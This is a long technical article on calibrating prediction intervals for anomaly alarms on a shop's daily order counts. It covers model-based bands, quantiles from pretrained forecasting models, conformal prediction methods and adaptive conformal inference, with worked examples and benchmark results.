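### Why fitted bands are often too narrow

Even with the right shape, the SD itself is often too small. In R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow*, the statistician Rob Hyndman lists at least four sources of uncertainty in a forecast:

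- the random error in each new value;
- the estimates of the model's parameters;
- the choice of model;
- whether the process behind the historical data will continue.

Prediction intervals generally account only for random error. In 2002, Hyndman and his co-authors tested the intervals from exponential smoothing models on data not used to fit them. Nominal 95% intervals covered as little as 71% to 87% of the actual values, so the breach rate was 13% to 29% instead of 5%. At those rates the shop would have 47 to 106 false alarms a year instead of 18. If the errors were normal, the true SD was about 1.3 to 1.9 times the SD the models used.

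Parameter estimates matter most at long horizons. Hyndman's example is a random walk with drift, in which the series also grows by a constant amount each day. The model estimates the drift as the average of the past daily changes, and any mistake in that average repeats on every day of the forecast. With n past values, the variance h days ahead is:

σ² × [h + h²/(n − 1)]

The h inside the brackets comes from the random errors, and h²/(n − 1) comes from uncertainty about the drift. With 50 past values, as in Hyndman's example, uncertainty about the drift widens the band by 1% one day ahead and by 35% forty days ahead. A 95% band that leaves out this uncertainty covers only about 85% of values at forty days. In the R package `forecast`, the function `rwf` includes it, but `Arima` leaves it out when fitting the same model.

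Chatfield considers this effect small for most series, since it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. It can matter with fewer than about 50 observations, particularly for models with many parameters. An example is a shop that has been open for two months and wants a model with weekday effects.

*Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models* (Snyder, Ord and Koehler, 1997) describes a way to include parameter uncertainty in Holt-Winters forecasts by simulation. Before simulating each path, the software draws values of σ and the smoothing parameters from distributions that reflect how uncertain the estimates are. The paths then vary both because future orders are random and because the parameter estimates are uncertain. The standard method, which Snyder and colleagues call "plug-in", uses the same estimates for every path. Hyndman wrote that forecasters almost never simulated parameter and model uncertainty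 because it took too long, though he thought faster computers might change this.

Choosing a model's form can reduce interval coverage more than estimating its parameters does. ARIMA models forecast a series from its recent values and recent errors, often after "differencing", which replaces each value with its change from the one before. Free Range Stats' *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) simulated 10,000 series of 100 values from one ARIMA model, fitted models to the first 90 values and forecast the last ten. When the software was given the correct form and estimated only the parameters, the 80% and 95% intervals covered slightly less than they should. When the software also had to choose the form, coverage was clearly lower, and it got worse as the forecast horizon grew.

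According to Free Range Stats, the main problem is probably the amount of differencing. This is plausible, because a model without differencing treats a wandering series as one that returns to a fixed average, so its prediction interval soon stops widening. Real series should be harder than the ones in this test, where the true model was always among the candidates and the process never changed.

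A change in the process, such as the shop's level shift, can do more damage than any of this, and no estimate from the old data could have allowed for it.

### When a fitted band is too wide

A past disturbance makes the intervals too wide if the model treats it as ordinary noise. *Foundation or Formula?* tested forecasting methods on 7,200 series from nine simulated processes, with between 24 and 200 observations in each series and a horizon of 12 steps. In one process, the level jumped by ten standard deviations of the noise about 70% of the way through the history. For that process, the 80% intervals from all the classical methods covered between 96.6% and 99.9% of later values.

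If 55 of the shop's 56 daily errors have an SD of 400 orders and the other is 4,000 because of a sudden jump, the estimated SD is 665. An 80% band with that SD covers 97% of normal days. As with the outlier in Snowflake's jacket sales, the band hides real faults for as long as the jump stays in the history.

Coverage also depends on the length of the history. On average across the nine processes, the classical bands were too narrow with 24 observations and reached or exceeded their nominal coverage with 96 or more. Hyndman's statement that almost all prediction intervals from time series models are too narrow therefore describes a common failure but is too strong as a general rule.

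### Bands from pretrained models

Pretrained models such as t0 take in the shop's recent history and output several quantiles for each future day, rather than estimating a σ for the series and applying a formula. An 80% band runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile. Developers train the model to reduce the pinball loss of its quantiles across a very large collection of series. Correct quantiles get the lowest loss, so training pushes the model towards calibration, at least on average over the training data.

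Adler and colleagues checked how well this works for five pretrained models: Chronos-Bolt, Moirai 2.0, TimesFM, TiRex and YingLong. They compared them with ARIMA and with N-BEATS, a neural network that they trained separately on each dataset. All the models forecast 64 steps ahead on six datasets. The table gives each model's calibration error, averaged over the quantiles from 10% to 90%:

| Dataset | Five pretrained models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
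|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly online reviews | 1.2% to 1.5% | 6.1% | 17.6% |
| Daily shop sales | 3.1% to 5.2% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Blood glucose | 3.1% to 5.0% | 9.2% | 14.1% |
| Heart rate | 4.8% to 7.7% | 12.1% | 20.4% |
| Daily crime reports | 1.4% to 3.5% | 10.3% | 16.8% |
| Monthly patent filings | 15.4% to 25.9% | 24.2% | 24.7% |

The pretrained models were near or below 5% on every dataset except the patents, where all seven models' bands were too narrow. The two models that had trained on the shop sales had the largest errors of the five, so prior exposure doesn't explain the good results on that dataset.

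On the other five datasets, the ARIMA and N-BEATS bands were too wide. For shop sales, Adler and colleagues measured coverage at four nominal levels from 20% to 80%. On average, coverage was 26 percentage points above the nominal level for ARIMA and 20 points above it for N-BEATS. Coverage for the pretrained models ranged from 5 points below the nominal level to 3 points above it, and their bands were less than half as wide as ARIMA's.

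The ARIMA figures are suspicious, however. Adler and colleagues also ran every model on pure random noise, where ARIMA should be close to perfect, and ARIMA's bands came out twice as wide as the noise. They were far too wide again on a simulated series in which each value depended partly on the one before. *Foundation or Formula?* used ARIMA from the same software library on a process of that type, and its 80% bands covered 78% of values. ARIMA does not normally produce bands that wide, so the excess width probably came from something in the set-up of the 2025 study. The study's evidence that the pretrained models were well calibrated still stands, but the comparison probably exaggerates their advantage over ARIMA.

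Some pretrained models can forecast only a limited number of steps at once, such as 64, and reach further by treating their own forecasts as data. Adler and colleagues found that 256-step forecasts made this way had intervals that were consistently too narrow, and more so when the model worked in shorter blocks. This hardly matters for alarms on daily data, but 256 steps of hourly data is less than 11 days. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast that far without reusing their own output, did not have this problem to a significant degree.

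*Foundation or Formula?* gives a less favourable picture of a newer model, TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026. This is the model whose 80% bands were close to their nominal level on average but covered as little as 58.3% in one combination of process and length. Averaged over the four lengths, the coverage of 80% bands for five of the nine processes was:

| Simulated process | TimesFM-3 | AutoARIMA | AutoETS |
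|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to a fixed average | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Wanders, with upward drift | 70% | 71% | 62% |
| Seasonal pattern that slowly changes | 85% | 76% | 66% |
| Large level shift in the history | 86% | 99% | 99% |
| Mostly days with zero sales | 82% | 84% | 84% |

AutoARIMA and AutoETS automatically choose an ARIMA or exponential smoothing model for each series. TimesFM-3, AutoARIMA and AutoETS all gave bands that were too narrow for the drifting process. After a level shift, TimesFM-3 did much better than the two classical methods, with bands about half as wide. In a typical combination of process and length, its coverage was 4.7 percentage points from the nominal level, against 6.6 for AutoARIMA and 10.1 for AutoETS. This improvement is too small for a shop to skip its own coverage check.

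The case for TimesFM-3 is weaker still on real data. On 1,000 monthly series from a forecasting competition, its 80% bands covered 76.5% of values, against 80.1% for a combination of three classical methods. This result may be a better guide for a business than the simulated series, which have no holidays or measurement errors, although monthly results are of little use for judging performance on daily data. The licence for TimesFM-3 also excludes commercial use without a separate agreement.

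The studies give no single correction for every band. Widening all bands by 30% would help a fitted model with a short or drifting history but hurt one with an old level shift in its data. Pretrained models usually have coverage closer to the nominal level, but it can still be far off on a particular series, as it was on the patents. Adler and colleagues did not test how their models respond when a series changes, which is what a monitoring team most needs to know.

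### The missing tail quantiles

Almost all of this evidence concerns bands of 80% or narrower, while alarms usually need 95% or 99%. TimesFM-3 supplies only the nine quantiles from 10% to 90%, so its widest band is 80%. Even if that band were perfectly calibrated, an alarm based on it would go off on about 73 normal days a year. A 99% band runs from the 0.5% quantile to the 99.5% quantile, and the user has to guess both.

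The 80% band leaves a lot of room for that guess. If the shop's 80% band is ±513 orders, the 99% band depends on the shape of the tails:

| Distribution of errors | 80% band | 99% band |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | ±513 | ±1,030 |
| Student's t, 10 degrees of freedom | ±513 | ±1,184 |
| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | ±513 | ±1,539 |

If the shop assumes the bell curve but the errors follow the last row, 3.7% of normal days will fall outside the band, giving about 13 false alarms a year instead of 4. If it makes the opposite mistake, the chance of catching a fault that removes 1,000 orders falls from 47% to 9%.

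Adler and colleagues evaluate the tails in an appendix, but only as far as the 10% and 90% quantiles. YingLong, whose bands tended to be too narrow, did relatively worse there than over the whole distribution. ARIMA did relatively better, partly because an 80% band that is too wide can exceed its nominal coverage by at most 20 points. These results don't show how either model performs at the 0.5% quantile.

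The shape of the distribution did matter in another experiment, in which Adler and colleagues replaced the output stage of each pretrained model with a bell curve output. The bands became consistently too wide. Student's t distribution and a mixture of several distributions did about as well as separate quantiles. Errors with heavy tails would produce this pattern, as in the shop's example, where the bell curve was too wide at 80% and too narrow at 99%.

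Some software substitutes another quantile when the requested one is missing, and a user may not notice. The model t0 outputs five quantiles, from 10% to 90%. If a user requests the 1% quantile, the released package returns the 10% quantile. Meyer and colleagues measured the effect across 97 forecasting tasks and found that 10.9% of actual values fell below the supposed 1% quantile and 89.3% below the supposed 99% quantile. The band between the two therefore covers 78.4% of values instead of the nominal 98%. With this band, the shop would get about 79 false alarms a year instead of 7.

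Meyer and colleagues also tested a repair that needs no retraining. It assumes that the probability of exceeding a value shrinks exponentially beyond the 90% quantile, and it takes the rate from the two highest quantiles that the model supplies. Writing Q(q) for the quantile at level q, the upper tail is:

Q(q) = Q(0.9) + [Q(0.9) − Q(0.75)] × ln(0.1/(1 − q)) / ln(2.5)

The lower tail is the mirror image. With this change the 98% band covered 96.8% of values and was breached about 12 times a year, which is still too often but down from 79. For the shop, whose errors follow the bell curve, the formula makes the band too wide. It gives a 99% band of ±1,306 orders instead of ±1,030, and only about one normal day in 900 would breach it. An exponential tail is therefore a reasonable default, but it is still an assumption about days that the model gives no information about.

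Other models supply finer quantiles. Chronos-2 has 21 trained quantiles, including 1% and 99%. Toto outputs a full distribution, from which the software draws 256 random samples and ranks them. Meyer and colleagues compared both with TiRex, which has the same limitation as t0, on a subset of 12 tasks:

| Model | How it obtains the 1% and 99% quantiles | Coverage of 80% band | Coverage of 98% band |
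|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | trained outputs | 74.4% | 97.5% |
| Toto | 256 random samples | 78.3% | 96.3% |
| TiRex | repeats the 10% and 90% quantiles | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| t0, as released | repeats the 10% and 90% quantiles | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| t0, exponential tails | formula above | 79.8% | 96.8% |

Chronos-2 had the worst 80% band but the best 98% band, so a company choosing a model by 80% coverage would have ranked it last, although it is the best of these models for alarms. The comparison covers only 12 tasks, so the small differences between Chronos-2, Toto and the repaired t0 may not hold elsewhere.

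Chronos-2 still cannot produce a 99% band without extrapolation, because its outermost quantiles form a 98% band. Toto can, but its 0.5% quantile, estimated from 256 samples, depends on the lowest one or two. Drawing more samples would make the estimate steadier but slower to compute, and Toto already needed about two hours of sampling for the 12 tasks.

TabPFN-TS can supply any quantile. Hoo, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Tables to Time* how they built it from a model for data tables, turning each day into a row with features such as the weekday and the month. The model divides the possible values into bins and gives each bin a probability, so the software can find the 0.5% quantile by adding up the probabilities from the lowest bin. But Hoo and colleagues scored its forecasts only at the nine quantiles from 10% to 90%, so the accuracy of its tails is unknown.

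There is also some evidence that TabPFN-TS's bands can be too wide. Potapczynski, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables*, show a monthly series for which its 90% band includes values from the distant past that no longer fit the trend. They attribute this to the model weighting old and recent observations equally. They chose the example to illustrate a weakness that their own competing model is meant to fix, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. For a growing shop, such a band would put the lower limit near last year's order counts, so a fault that cut orders to that level would raise no alarm.

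## Intervals set from past forecast errors

A company that stores its forecasts beside the actual values can set the limits of the band from its past errors, without deriving a standard deviation from a model or guessing the shape of the tails. If 95% of the shop's past forecasts were within 800 orders of the actual count, the obvious band for tomorrow is the forecast ± 800. The main difficulty is deciding which errors to use and how many are enough.

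### Early methods

Williams and Goodman described the basic procedure in 1971. They fitted a model to part of a series, forecast the values that followed, recorded the errors, then added one observation and repeated the process. Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, proposed a shortcut because he thought this procedure so tedious that nobody seemed to have reported using it since. He fitted the model once and measured the SD of its errors on the same data, separately for each horizon. He then replaced the normal multiplier with one from Chebyshev's inequality, under which the probability of a value k or more SDs from the mean is at most 1/k² for any distribution with a finite variance. For a 95% band, 1/k² is 0.05, so k is 4.47, more than twice the usual 1.96.

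Gardner tested both multipliers on 111 series from a forecasting competition. The nominal 95% bands contained 95.8% of later values with Chebyshev's multiplier and 79.1% with the normal one. Chebyshev's multiplier is far too large for most distributions, but the standard deviation was too small because Gardner measured it on the data used to fit the model. The two mistakes happened to cancel overall, but not for series with fewer than 20 observations, where the Chebyshev bands covered only 82.7%.

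If the shop's SD of 400 is correct, Chebyshev's 95% band is ±1,789 orders. A fault that removes 1,000 orders then has a 2.4% chance of raising an alert, compared with 71% for the ordinary band.

Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, returned to the 1971 procedure. They forecast each value from a fixed number of preceding ones, such as the last 30, and took quantiles of the resulting errors. These errors include the effects of wrong parameters and a wrong model, which the usual formula leaves out. In their simulations, each series had 120 observations, and the 80% bands covered:

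| What was wrong | Steps ahead | Model's own band | Quantiles of past errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast biased by one SD | 1 | 59.5% | 78.2% |
| Skewed errors treated as normal | 1 | 89.1% | 78.1% |
| Random walk fitted to a series that returns to its average | 10 | 91.6% | 76.3% |
| Model that returns to its average fitted to a random walk | 10 | 67.5% | 71.2% |

The first row shows the benefit of keeping the sign of each error. If the shop's forecasts run 400 orders too low, the usual ±784 band covers only 83% of normal days. The quantiles of the signed errors are centred on +400, so they move the band up by 400 and restore coverage without widening it.

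Lee and Scholtes proved that, for any forecasting model, coverage approaches the nominal level as the record grows, provided the series is stationary and each forecast is based on the same number of observations. If that number grows, the model's parameter estimates improve over time, and the old errors no longer represent the current ones. Lee and Scholtes recommend at least 120 observations for forecasts of up to ten steps ahead.

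### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee that holds for small samples too. The most common version, split conformal prediction, keeps the data for fitting the model apart from the data for measuring its errors. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give these steps:

1. Fit the forecasting model on one part of the data.
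2. Forecast the n values in the other part, called the calibration set, and record the absolute errors.
3. Sort the errors and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where 1 − α is the nominal level.
4. Make the band the new forecast ± that error.

Suppose the shop has 19 calibration days, with these absolute errors in order of size: 20, 45, 80, 95, 130, 160, 175, 215, 240, 260, 310, 330, 380, 420, 450, 520, 590, 670 and 910. For a 90% band, the position is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th error is 670, so the band is ±670, or 9,330 to 10,670 orders. For a 95% band, the position is 0.95 × 20 = 19, which gives ±910, or 9,090 to 10,910. Tuesday's count of 9,100 is just inside the 95% band.

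Tomorrow's value falls inside the band with a probability of at least 1 − α, provided that the calibration days and tomorrow are exchangeable. Tomorrow's error is then equally likely to take any rank among the 20 errors, from smallest to largest. It falls outside the ±910 band only if it is the largest, which has a probability of 1 in 20. This guarantee holds whatever the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the model, but a poor model produces a wide band.

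The ranking also explains why the formula uses n + 1 instead of n. With 20 past errors, the 19th smallest covers 95% of them. But tomorrow's error is one of 21, so it has only a 19/21, or 90.5%, chance of being no larger than the 19th smallest past error, and the formula uses the 20th instead.

The method can also rank measures of surprise other than the absolute error. For example, the shop may have a pretrained model whose widest band is the 80% band of ±513 orders. The shop can record how far each past value fell outside the nearest limit, counting values inside the band as negative, and widen the band on each side by the 99% quantile of these distances. With the shop's errors, this adds about 517 orders to each side and gives the correct 99% band of ±1,030 without assuming anything about the tails. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*,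 note that measures built on forecast quantiles often give tighter intervals.

### What the guarantee does not cover

The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the shop might have had, but the shop has only one. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent errors without ties, the true coverage of a single band follows a Beta distribution with a mean of 1 − α and a variance of α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For a 95% band set from 19 errors, the standard deviation of the coverage is 4.8 percentage points, and the true coverage has a 13.5% chance of being below 90%, which would give the shop more than twice as many false alarms as it planned for. With a year of errors, the standard deviation is about 1.1 points.

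The guarantee also averages over all kinds of days, so the band described earlier satisfies it even though it fails mainly on Sundays. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee coverage under every possible condition if the data may follow any continuous distribution.

Days of the week are easier because there are only seven. The shop can rank Sunday errors separately, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction, and the guarantee then holds for Sundays. However, collecting 99 Sunday errors takes nearly two years. The shop can instead divide each error by the typical error for its day of the week and rank all the ratios together. This needs less data but assumes that Sunday errors differ from the others only in size.

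### Why time series break the assumption

Business data are rarely exchangeable. Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, describe a website that calibrates its band on data from January to November. A viral video triples its traffic on 1 December, and every later error is much larger than those in the calibration set. They also describe volatility clustering, in which turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days. A band calibrated in a calm period is then too narrow in a turbulent one, even if the forecasts are right on average.

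The ranking argument requires only that the errors be exchangeable, which is a much weaker condition than exchangeable orders. Swapping a Friday's order count with a Sunday's would be obvious on a chart, but if the forecast accounts for weekdays, swapping the two days' errors may not be. A company that removes the trend and the weekly pattern before calibrating therefore restores much of the guarantee.

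Mild dependence between days has little effect on average coverage. Stocker and colleagues prove that the coverage of split conformal prediction stays close to its nominal level when a series is stationary and its dependence on the past fades quickly. In their simulations with 300 calibration errors and a 90% target, average coverage was close to 90% for three stationary processes, including one with volatility clustering, but fell to about 84% after a jump in the mean. Even when average coverage is close to the target, a band of constant width will tend to have runs of breaches if volatility clusters.

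### The smallest possible false alarm rate

The 19 errors in the example are too few for a finite 99% band. The position would be 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, which rounds up to 20, and there is no 20th error. The formula then gives an infinitely wide band, so no observation can trigger an alarm.

In general, the position (1 − α)(n + 1) must be no greater than n, which means that α must be at least 1/(n + 1). With n past errors, this is the smallest false alarm rate that a finite band can guarantee. It applies to a band that ranks absolute errors. If the company wants separate limits for drops and spikes, each side gets only half of the permitted breaches, and the record must be about twice as long:

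| Nominal level | Errors needed, absolute errors | Daily data | Errors needed, separate limits | Daily data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 19 days | 39 | 39 days |
| 99% | 99 | 14 weeks | 199 | 28 weeks |
| 99.9% | 999 | 2.7 years | 1,999 | 5.5 years |

A 99% interval may be enough for a single shop, but a company that monitors 1,000 metrics would get about ten false alarms a day. A 99.9% interval would reduce that to about one, but few companies have the 2.7 years of comparable errors it requires for each metric. If the software has one year of errors and uses the largest as the limit instead of an infinite band, the breach rate is 1/366, or about 2.7 false alarms a day across the 1,000 metrics.

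Even the minimum number of errors is too few for a stable band. With exactly 999 daily errors, the 99.9% limit is the largest error of the past 2.7 years, which may well have been an unlabelled outage.

A longer record gives some protection from unlabelled outages, but only if there are few of them. With 365 errors, the 99% limit is the third largest, or about 1,060 orders for the shop. If the record includes two outages with errors of 4,000 orders, the third largest error is still from a normal day, and the limit rises only to about 1,200. With three outages, the limit is 4,000. The usual formula would give about 1,390 in that case, because the three outages raise the estimated SD from 400 to 539. Before using ranked errors, a company should therefore compare the number of likely outages in its record with the number of errors beyond the limit.

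### Pooling errors from similar metrics

A company with ten sister shops and 100 days of history for each has 1,000 forecast errors in total, enough for a 99.9% band. Since the shops differ in size, the company would first divide each error by the typical error for that shop. Pooling the scaled errors assumes that they follow the same distribution in every shop.

If the scaling is poor, some shops get far too many alarms and others too few. Suppose the errors have an SD of 300 orders in five quiet shops and 500 in five noisy ones, and the company pools them without scaling. The pooled 99% limit is ±1,164 orders. Each noisy shop breaches it on 2% of normal days, and each quiet shop about once in 26 years. Coverage over all ten shops is still 99%, but the pooled band has a 29% chance of detecting a fault that removes 1,000 orders from a quiet shop, compared with 78% for a band set from that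 shop's own errors.

As with pooled coverage tests, events that affect every shop at once make the 1,000 errors less informative than 1,000 independent errors, because they all come from the same 100 days.

Sabashvili tested a version that treats each whole series, instead of each day, as exchangeable. It fits a separate model to every series, sets some series aside for calibration and pools their errors at each horizon. To keep a whole forecast path inside the band, it divides the permitted breach rate by the number of steps, so a 90% band for a 12-month path uses a 99.2% band for each month. The guarantee requires many similar series that are independent of one another. Sales in different industries may meet that condition better than sales at ten shops with the same owner and website.

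### Separate errors for each horizon

The simplest adaptation to forecasting is to rank the errors for each horizon separately. Every night the software records the errors of its forecasts made one day earlier, two days earlier and so on. The seven-day band, for example, uses only seven-day errors. The method needs no formula for how uncertainty grows with the horizon, because the recorded errors already reflect that growth. The software keeps adding new errors and can drop old ones, so the band slowly adjusts to changes in the series.

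At longer horizons, the same number of past errors provides less evidence because the forecasts overlap. By the 1/(n + 1) rule, 99 seven-day errors are enough for a 99% band, but they span only about 14 separate weeks, so the limit is less reliable than 99 independent errors would make it.

*Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) proposes extensions that adjust the band as each result arrives. They are designed to give the right coverage at each horizon on average over time, not for the whole path at once or for a forecast made on one particular night.

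### Giving recent errors more weight

Old errors may come from a time when the shop had different customers. Barber and colleagues keep the whole record but give each error a fixed weight between 0 and 1. A common choice is ρ raised to the error's age in days. With ρ = 0.99, yesterday's error has a weight of 0.99 and one from 100 days ago has 0.37. The limit of the band is then the weighted quantile, the error size below which 95% of the total weight lies.

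Their main result limits how much coverage a change in the series can cost:

loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢ × dᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of past error i, and dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the error sequence would change if error i swapped places with tomorrow's. It is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For exchangeable errors every dᵢ is zero, so the weights cause no loss of coverage. If the series has changed, the bound is small when the errors from before the change have little weight.

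For independent errors and an abrupt change k days ago, the bound is at most ρᵏ. Smaller values of ρ forget the old errors faster, but they also raise the smallest possible false alarm rate. The formula for the weighted quantile includes an infinitely large error with a weight of 1, which stands for tomorrow's unknown error. The band is finite only if that error's share of the total weight, 1/(1 + Σ wᵢ), is no more than α. Even with an endless record, the total weight can't exceed 1/(1 − ρ), so the share never falls below 1 − ρ:

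| ρ | Smallest possible false alarm rate | Bound on lost coverage 30 days after an abrupt change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 21 points |
| 0.98 | 2% | 55 points |
| 0.99 | 1% | 74 points |
| 0.995 | 0.5% | 86 points |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 97 points |

With ρ = 0.99, the 99% band is infinitely wide however long the record is. A finite 99.9% band needs ρ above 0.999, which gives errors from two years ago almost half the weight of yesterday's. A band of this type therefore cannot both react quickly and guarantee very rare false alarms.

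The bounds are very loose for alarms. If the shop's errors drift by one order a day, which is negligible beside an SD of 400, the formula for gradual drift with ρ = 0.99 still allows a coverage loss of up to 20 percentage points. Barber and colleagues point out that the loss adds to the breach rate instead of multiplying it, which matters most at high nominal levels. Losing one percentage point of coverage raises the false alarms of a 95% band by a fifth but doubles those of a 99% band.

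Their experiments give a better idea of the actual benefit. They forecast electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years, with a target of 90% and ρ = 0.99. They used full conformal prediction, a more expensive version that refits the model for each candidate value instead of setting data aside:

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 85.2% | 0.565 |
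| Recent errors weighted more | 89.0% | 0.606 |
| Recent data weighted more in both the errors and the model | 89.3% | 0.527 |

When the observations were shuffled into random order, the equal-weight method covered 89.9%, so the shortfall came from changes over time. Weighting the errors alone restored most of the lost coverage by widening the band. Weighting the model's training data as well improved the forecasts and made the band narrower than the original. The shop therefore has reason to improve an out-of-date forecast before adjusting the band around it.

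### Ensembles and forecasts of the error

Split conformal prediction sets aside part of the data for calibration, which is a problem when the history is short. *Conformal prediction for time series* introduced ensemble batch prediction intervals (EnbPI) in 2020 to avoid this. EnbPI trains perhaps 25 models, each on a random resample of the history. Because the sampling is with replacement, each day is missing from about 37% of the resamples, so around nine of the 25 models were trained without it. The average of their forecasts for that day gives a nearly out-of-sample error. A shop with 100 days of data gets 100 errors this way, just enough for a 99% band, whereas a half-and-half split would leave it with 50.

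As new days arrive, EnbPI adds their errors to the pool and drops the oldest, but it does not retrain the models. *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) warns that the original models will eventually stop describing a series that changes a lot. The band can widen as errors grow, but a wide band around an outdated forecast is of little use for finding faults. EnbPI's coverage guarantee is also weaker than split conformal prediction's, since it holds only approximately, for long records and stable errors.

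EnbPI takes one quantile from the whole pool of past errors, so its intervals are equally wide on typical and unusual days. *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2022) criticises the use of this approach when errors depend on one another, and proposes SPCI. This method trains a quantile random forest, a large set of decision trees, to predict the quantiles of the next error from recent errors. If the shop's errors have been large all week, SPCI can widen tomorrow's band, and after a calm week it can narrow it. It uses the narrowest of the possible pairs of limits, so false alarms may not divide evenly between drops and spikes.

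The forest must estimate the tails from the few past days that resemble today. If only 30 days in the record followed an equally turbulent week, they are too few to show much about an error expected once in 100 such days. SPCI is therefore more promising for an 80% or 90% band on a long series than for a 99% alarm band on a short one.

*Conformal Prediction for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) describes SPCI's intervals as often narrower than those of split conformal prediction and EnbPI, with no loss of coverage. Sabashvili reached the opposite conclusion in a January 2026 benchmark on sales data.

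### A benchmark on monthly sales

The benchmark is the closest published test to the shop's situation. Sabashvili forecast more than 3,000 monthly sales series from the entertainment, fashion, restaurant and electronics industries in several countries. AutoARIMA supplied the forecasts for the next 12 months, and eight methods set 90% bands around them with their default settings. The ranking uses the interval score:

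| Method | How it sets the band | Reached 90% | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-specific split conformal | Ranked errors at each horizon | Yes | Best |
| AutoARIMA's own band | Formula with normal errors | Yes | Second |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Ranked errors, with the level adjusted after each result | Yes | Third |
| AcMCP | Online adjustment plus a forecast of the next error | Yes | Below the top three |
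| Pooled across series | Errors of other series, for the whole 12-month path | Yes | Below the top three |
| Nixtla's conformal option | Errors from several past forecast dates | No | Below the top three |
| EnbPI | Errors from an ensemble | No | Below the top three |
| SPCI | Forecast quantiles of the error | No, by the most | Below the top three |

The order of the top three methods in the table became statistically significant only after Sabashvili added more series. The test compares average ranks, so it shows that horizon-specific calibration tended to rank higher, but not how much more accurate it was. A company that already has AutoARIMA's bands may gain little by switching, although this benchmark doesn't show how those bands perform at 99%.

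The results for EnbPI and SPCI are consistent with their weaknesses, since a monthly series has few errors for a random forest to learn from and both methods rely on stable errors. But some of the gap may come from differences between two versions of AutoARIMA, because Sabashvili used one software library's version for the horizon-specific and online methods and another's for the remaining five, including EnbPI, SPCI and AutoARIMA's own bands. Tuning might also have helped the more complex methods.

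The pooled method scores poorly partly because it is designed to keep all 12 months inside the band at once. Its monthly bands are therefore far wider than a 90% band needs to be, and the interval score penalises the extra width.

The benchmark's monthly data also make it less useful for judging alarms. A 99% band from ranked errors needs 99 past errors, which take more than eight years to collect from monthly data, so many companies' sales histories would have been too short to test at that level. A shop with daily data collects that many in about 14 weeks. For such a shop, horizon-specific calibration is a sensible default at 95% or 99%, because it is simple, it did best in the only large test on sales data, and the band can be checked by sorting past errors.

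## Keeping intervals calibrated when the series changes

A prediction interval set from past errors loses its calibration when the series changes. One way to correct it is to widen the interval when too many values fall outside it and narrow it when too few do. This is awkward for a monitoring team, because a run of values outside the interval can mean that the business has changed or that something is broken, and the rule widens the interval in both cases.

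### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed the best-known rule of this kind, adaptive conformal inference (ACI). It takes the band from the ranked past errors, as split conformal prediction does, but replaces the fixed error rate α with a working error rate αₜ that changes every day:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the value on day t fell outside the band and 0 otherwise, and the step size γ controls how fast the method reacts. The band for day t is wide enough to hold a share 1 − αₜ of past errors, so a lower working rate αₜ gives a wider band.

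Suppose the target is 5% and γ is 0.005, the value that Gibbs and Candès used. A breach changes the working rate by 0.005 × (0.05 − 1) = −0.00475, and a day inside the band raises it by 0.005 × 0.05 = 0.00025. It therefore takes 19 covered days to undo one breach, which is the ratio a 95% band should produce. If the shop's past errors follow the bell curve with an SD of 400, a run of breaches moves the band like this:

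| Breaches in a row | Working error rate | Band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | ±784 |
| 1 | 4.525% | ±801 |
| 5 | 2.625% | ±889 |
| 10 | 0.25% | ±1,209 |
| 11 | −0.225% | infinite |

After 11 breaches in a row, the working rate is below zero. The band must then hold more than 100% of the past errors, which only an infinite band can do.

Suppose a payment provider fails and orders stay at 6,000 a day for months. The shop gets an alert on each of the first 11 days. The working rate is then below zero, so the band is infinite and every day counts as covered. The rate rises by 0.025 percentage points a day, and after nine days it reaches zero and the band is finite again. The next count of 6,000 falls outside the band, the rate drops to −0.475%, and 19 more days pass without an alert. From then on the shop gets one alert every 20 days. ACI still achieves 95% coverage, but it does so by counting most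 days of the outage as covered.

A 99% band becomes infinite, and so stops flagging anomalies, much sooner. With the same published step size, three breaches in a row take the working rate from 1% to −0.485%. Each covered day then adds only 0.005 percentage points, so the band stays infinite for 97 days. A company that runs ACI at 99% could lose about three months of monitoring to a three-day fault.

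Gibbs and Candès instead forecast the daily volatility of 12 stocks with a 90% target, where an infinite band requires 23 consecutive breaches. Their coverage over 500-day stretches stayed within the range that chance would explain, while a fixed error rate failed badly in some periods, such as the 2008 financial crisis for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. They chose a step size of 0.005 because it gave stable bands on this data while still adapting. A larger step reacts faster but makes the band swing between too wide and too narrow, and a much smaller one hardly adapts.

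ACI's guarantee needs no assumption about the data. After T days, the gap between the breach rate and the target is at most:

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (T × γ)

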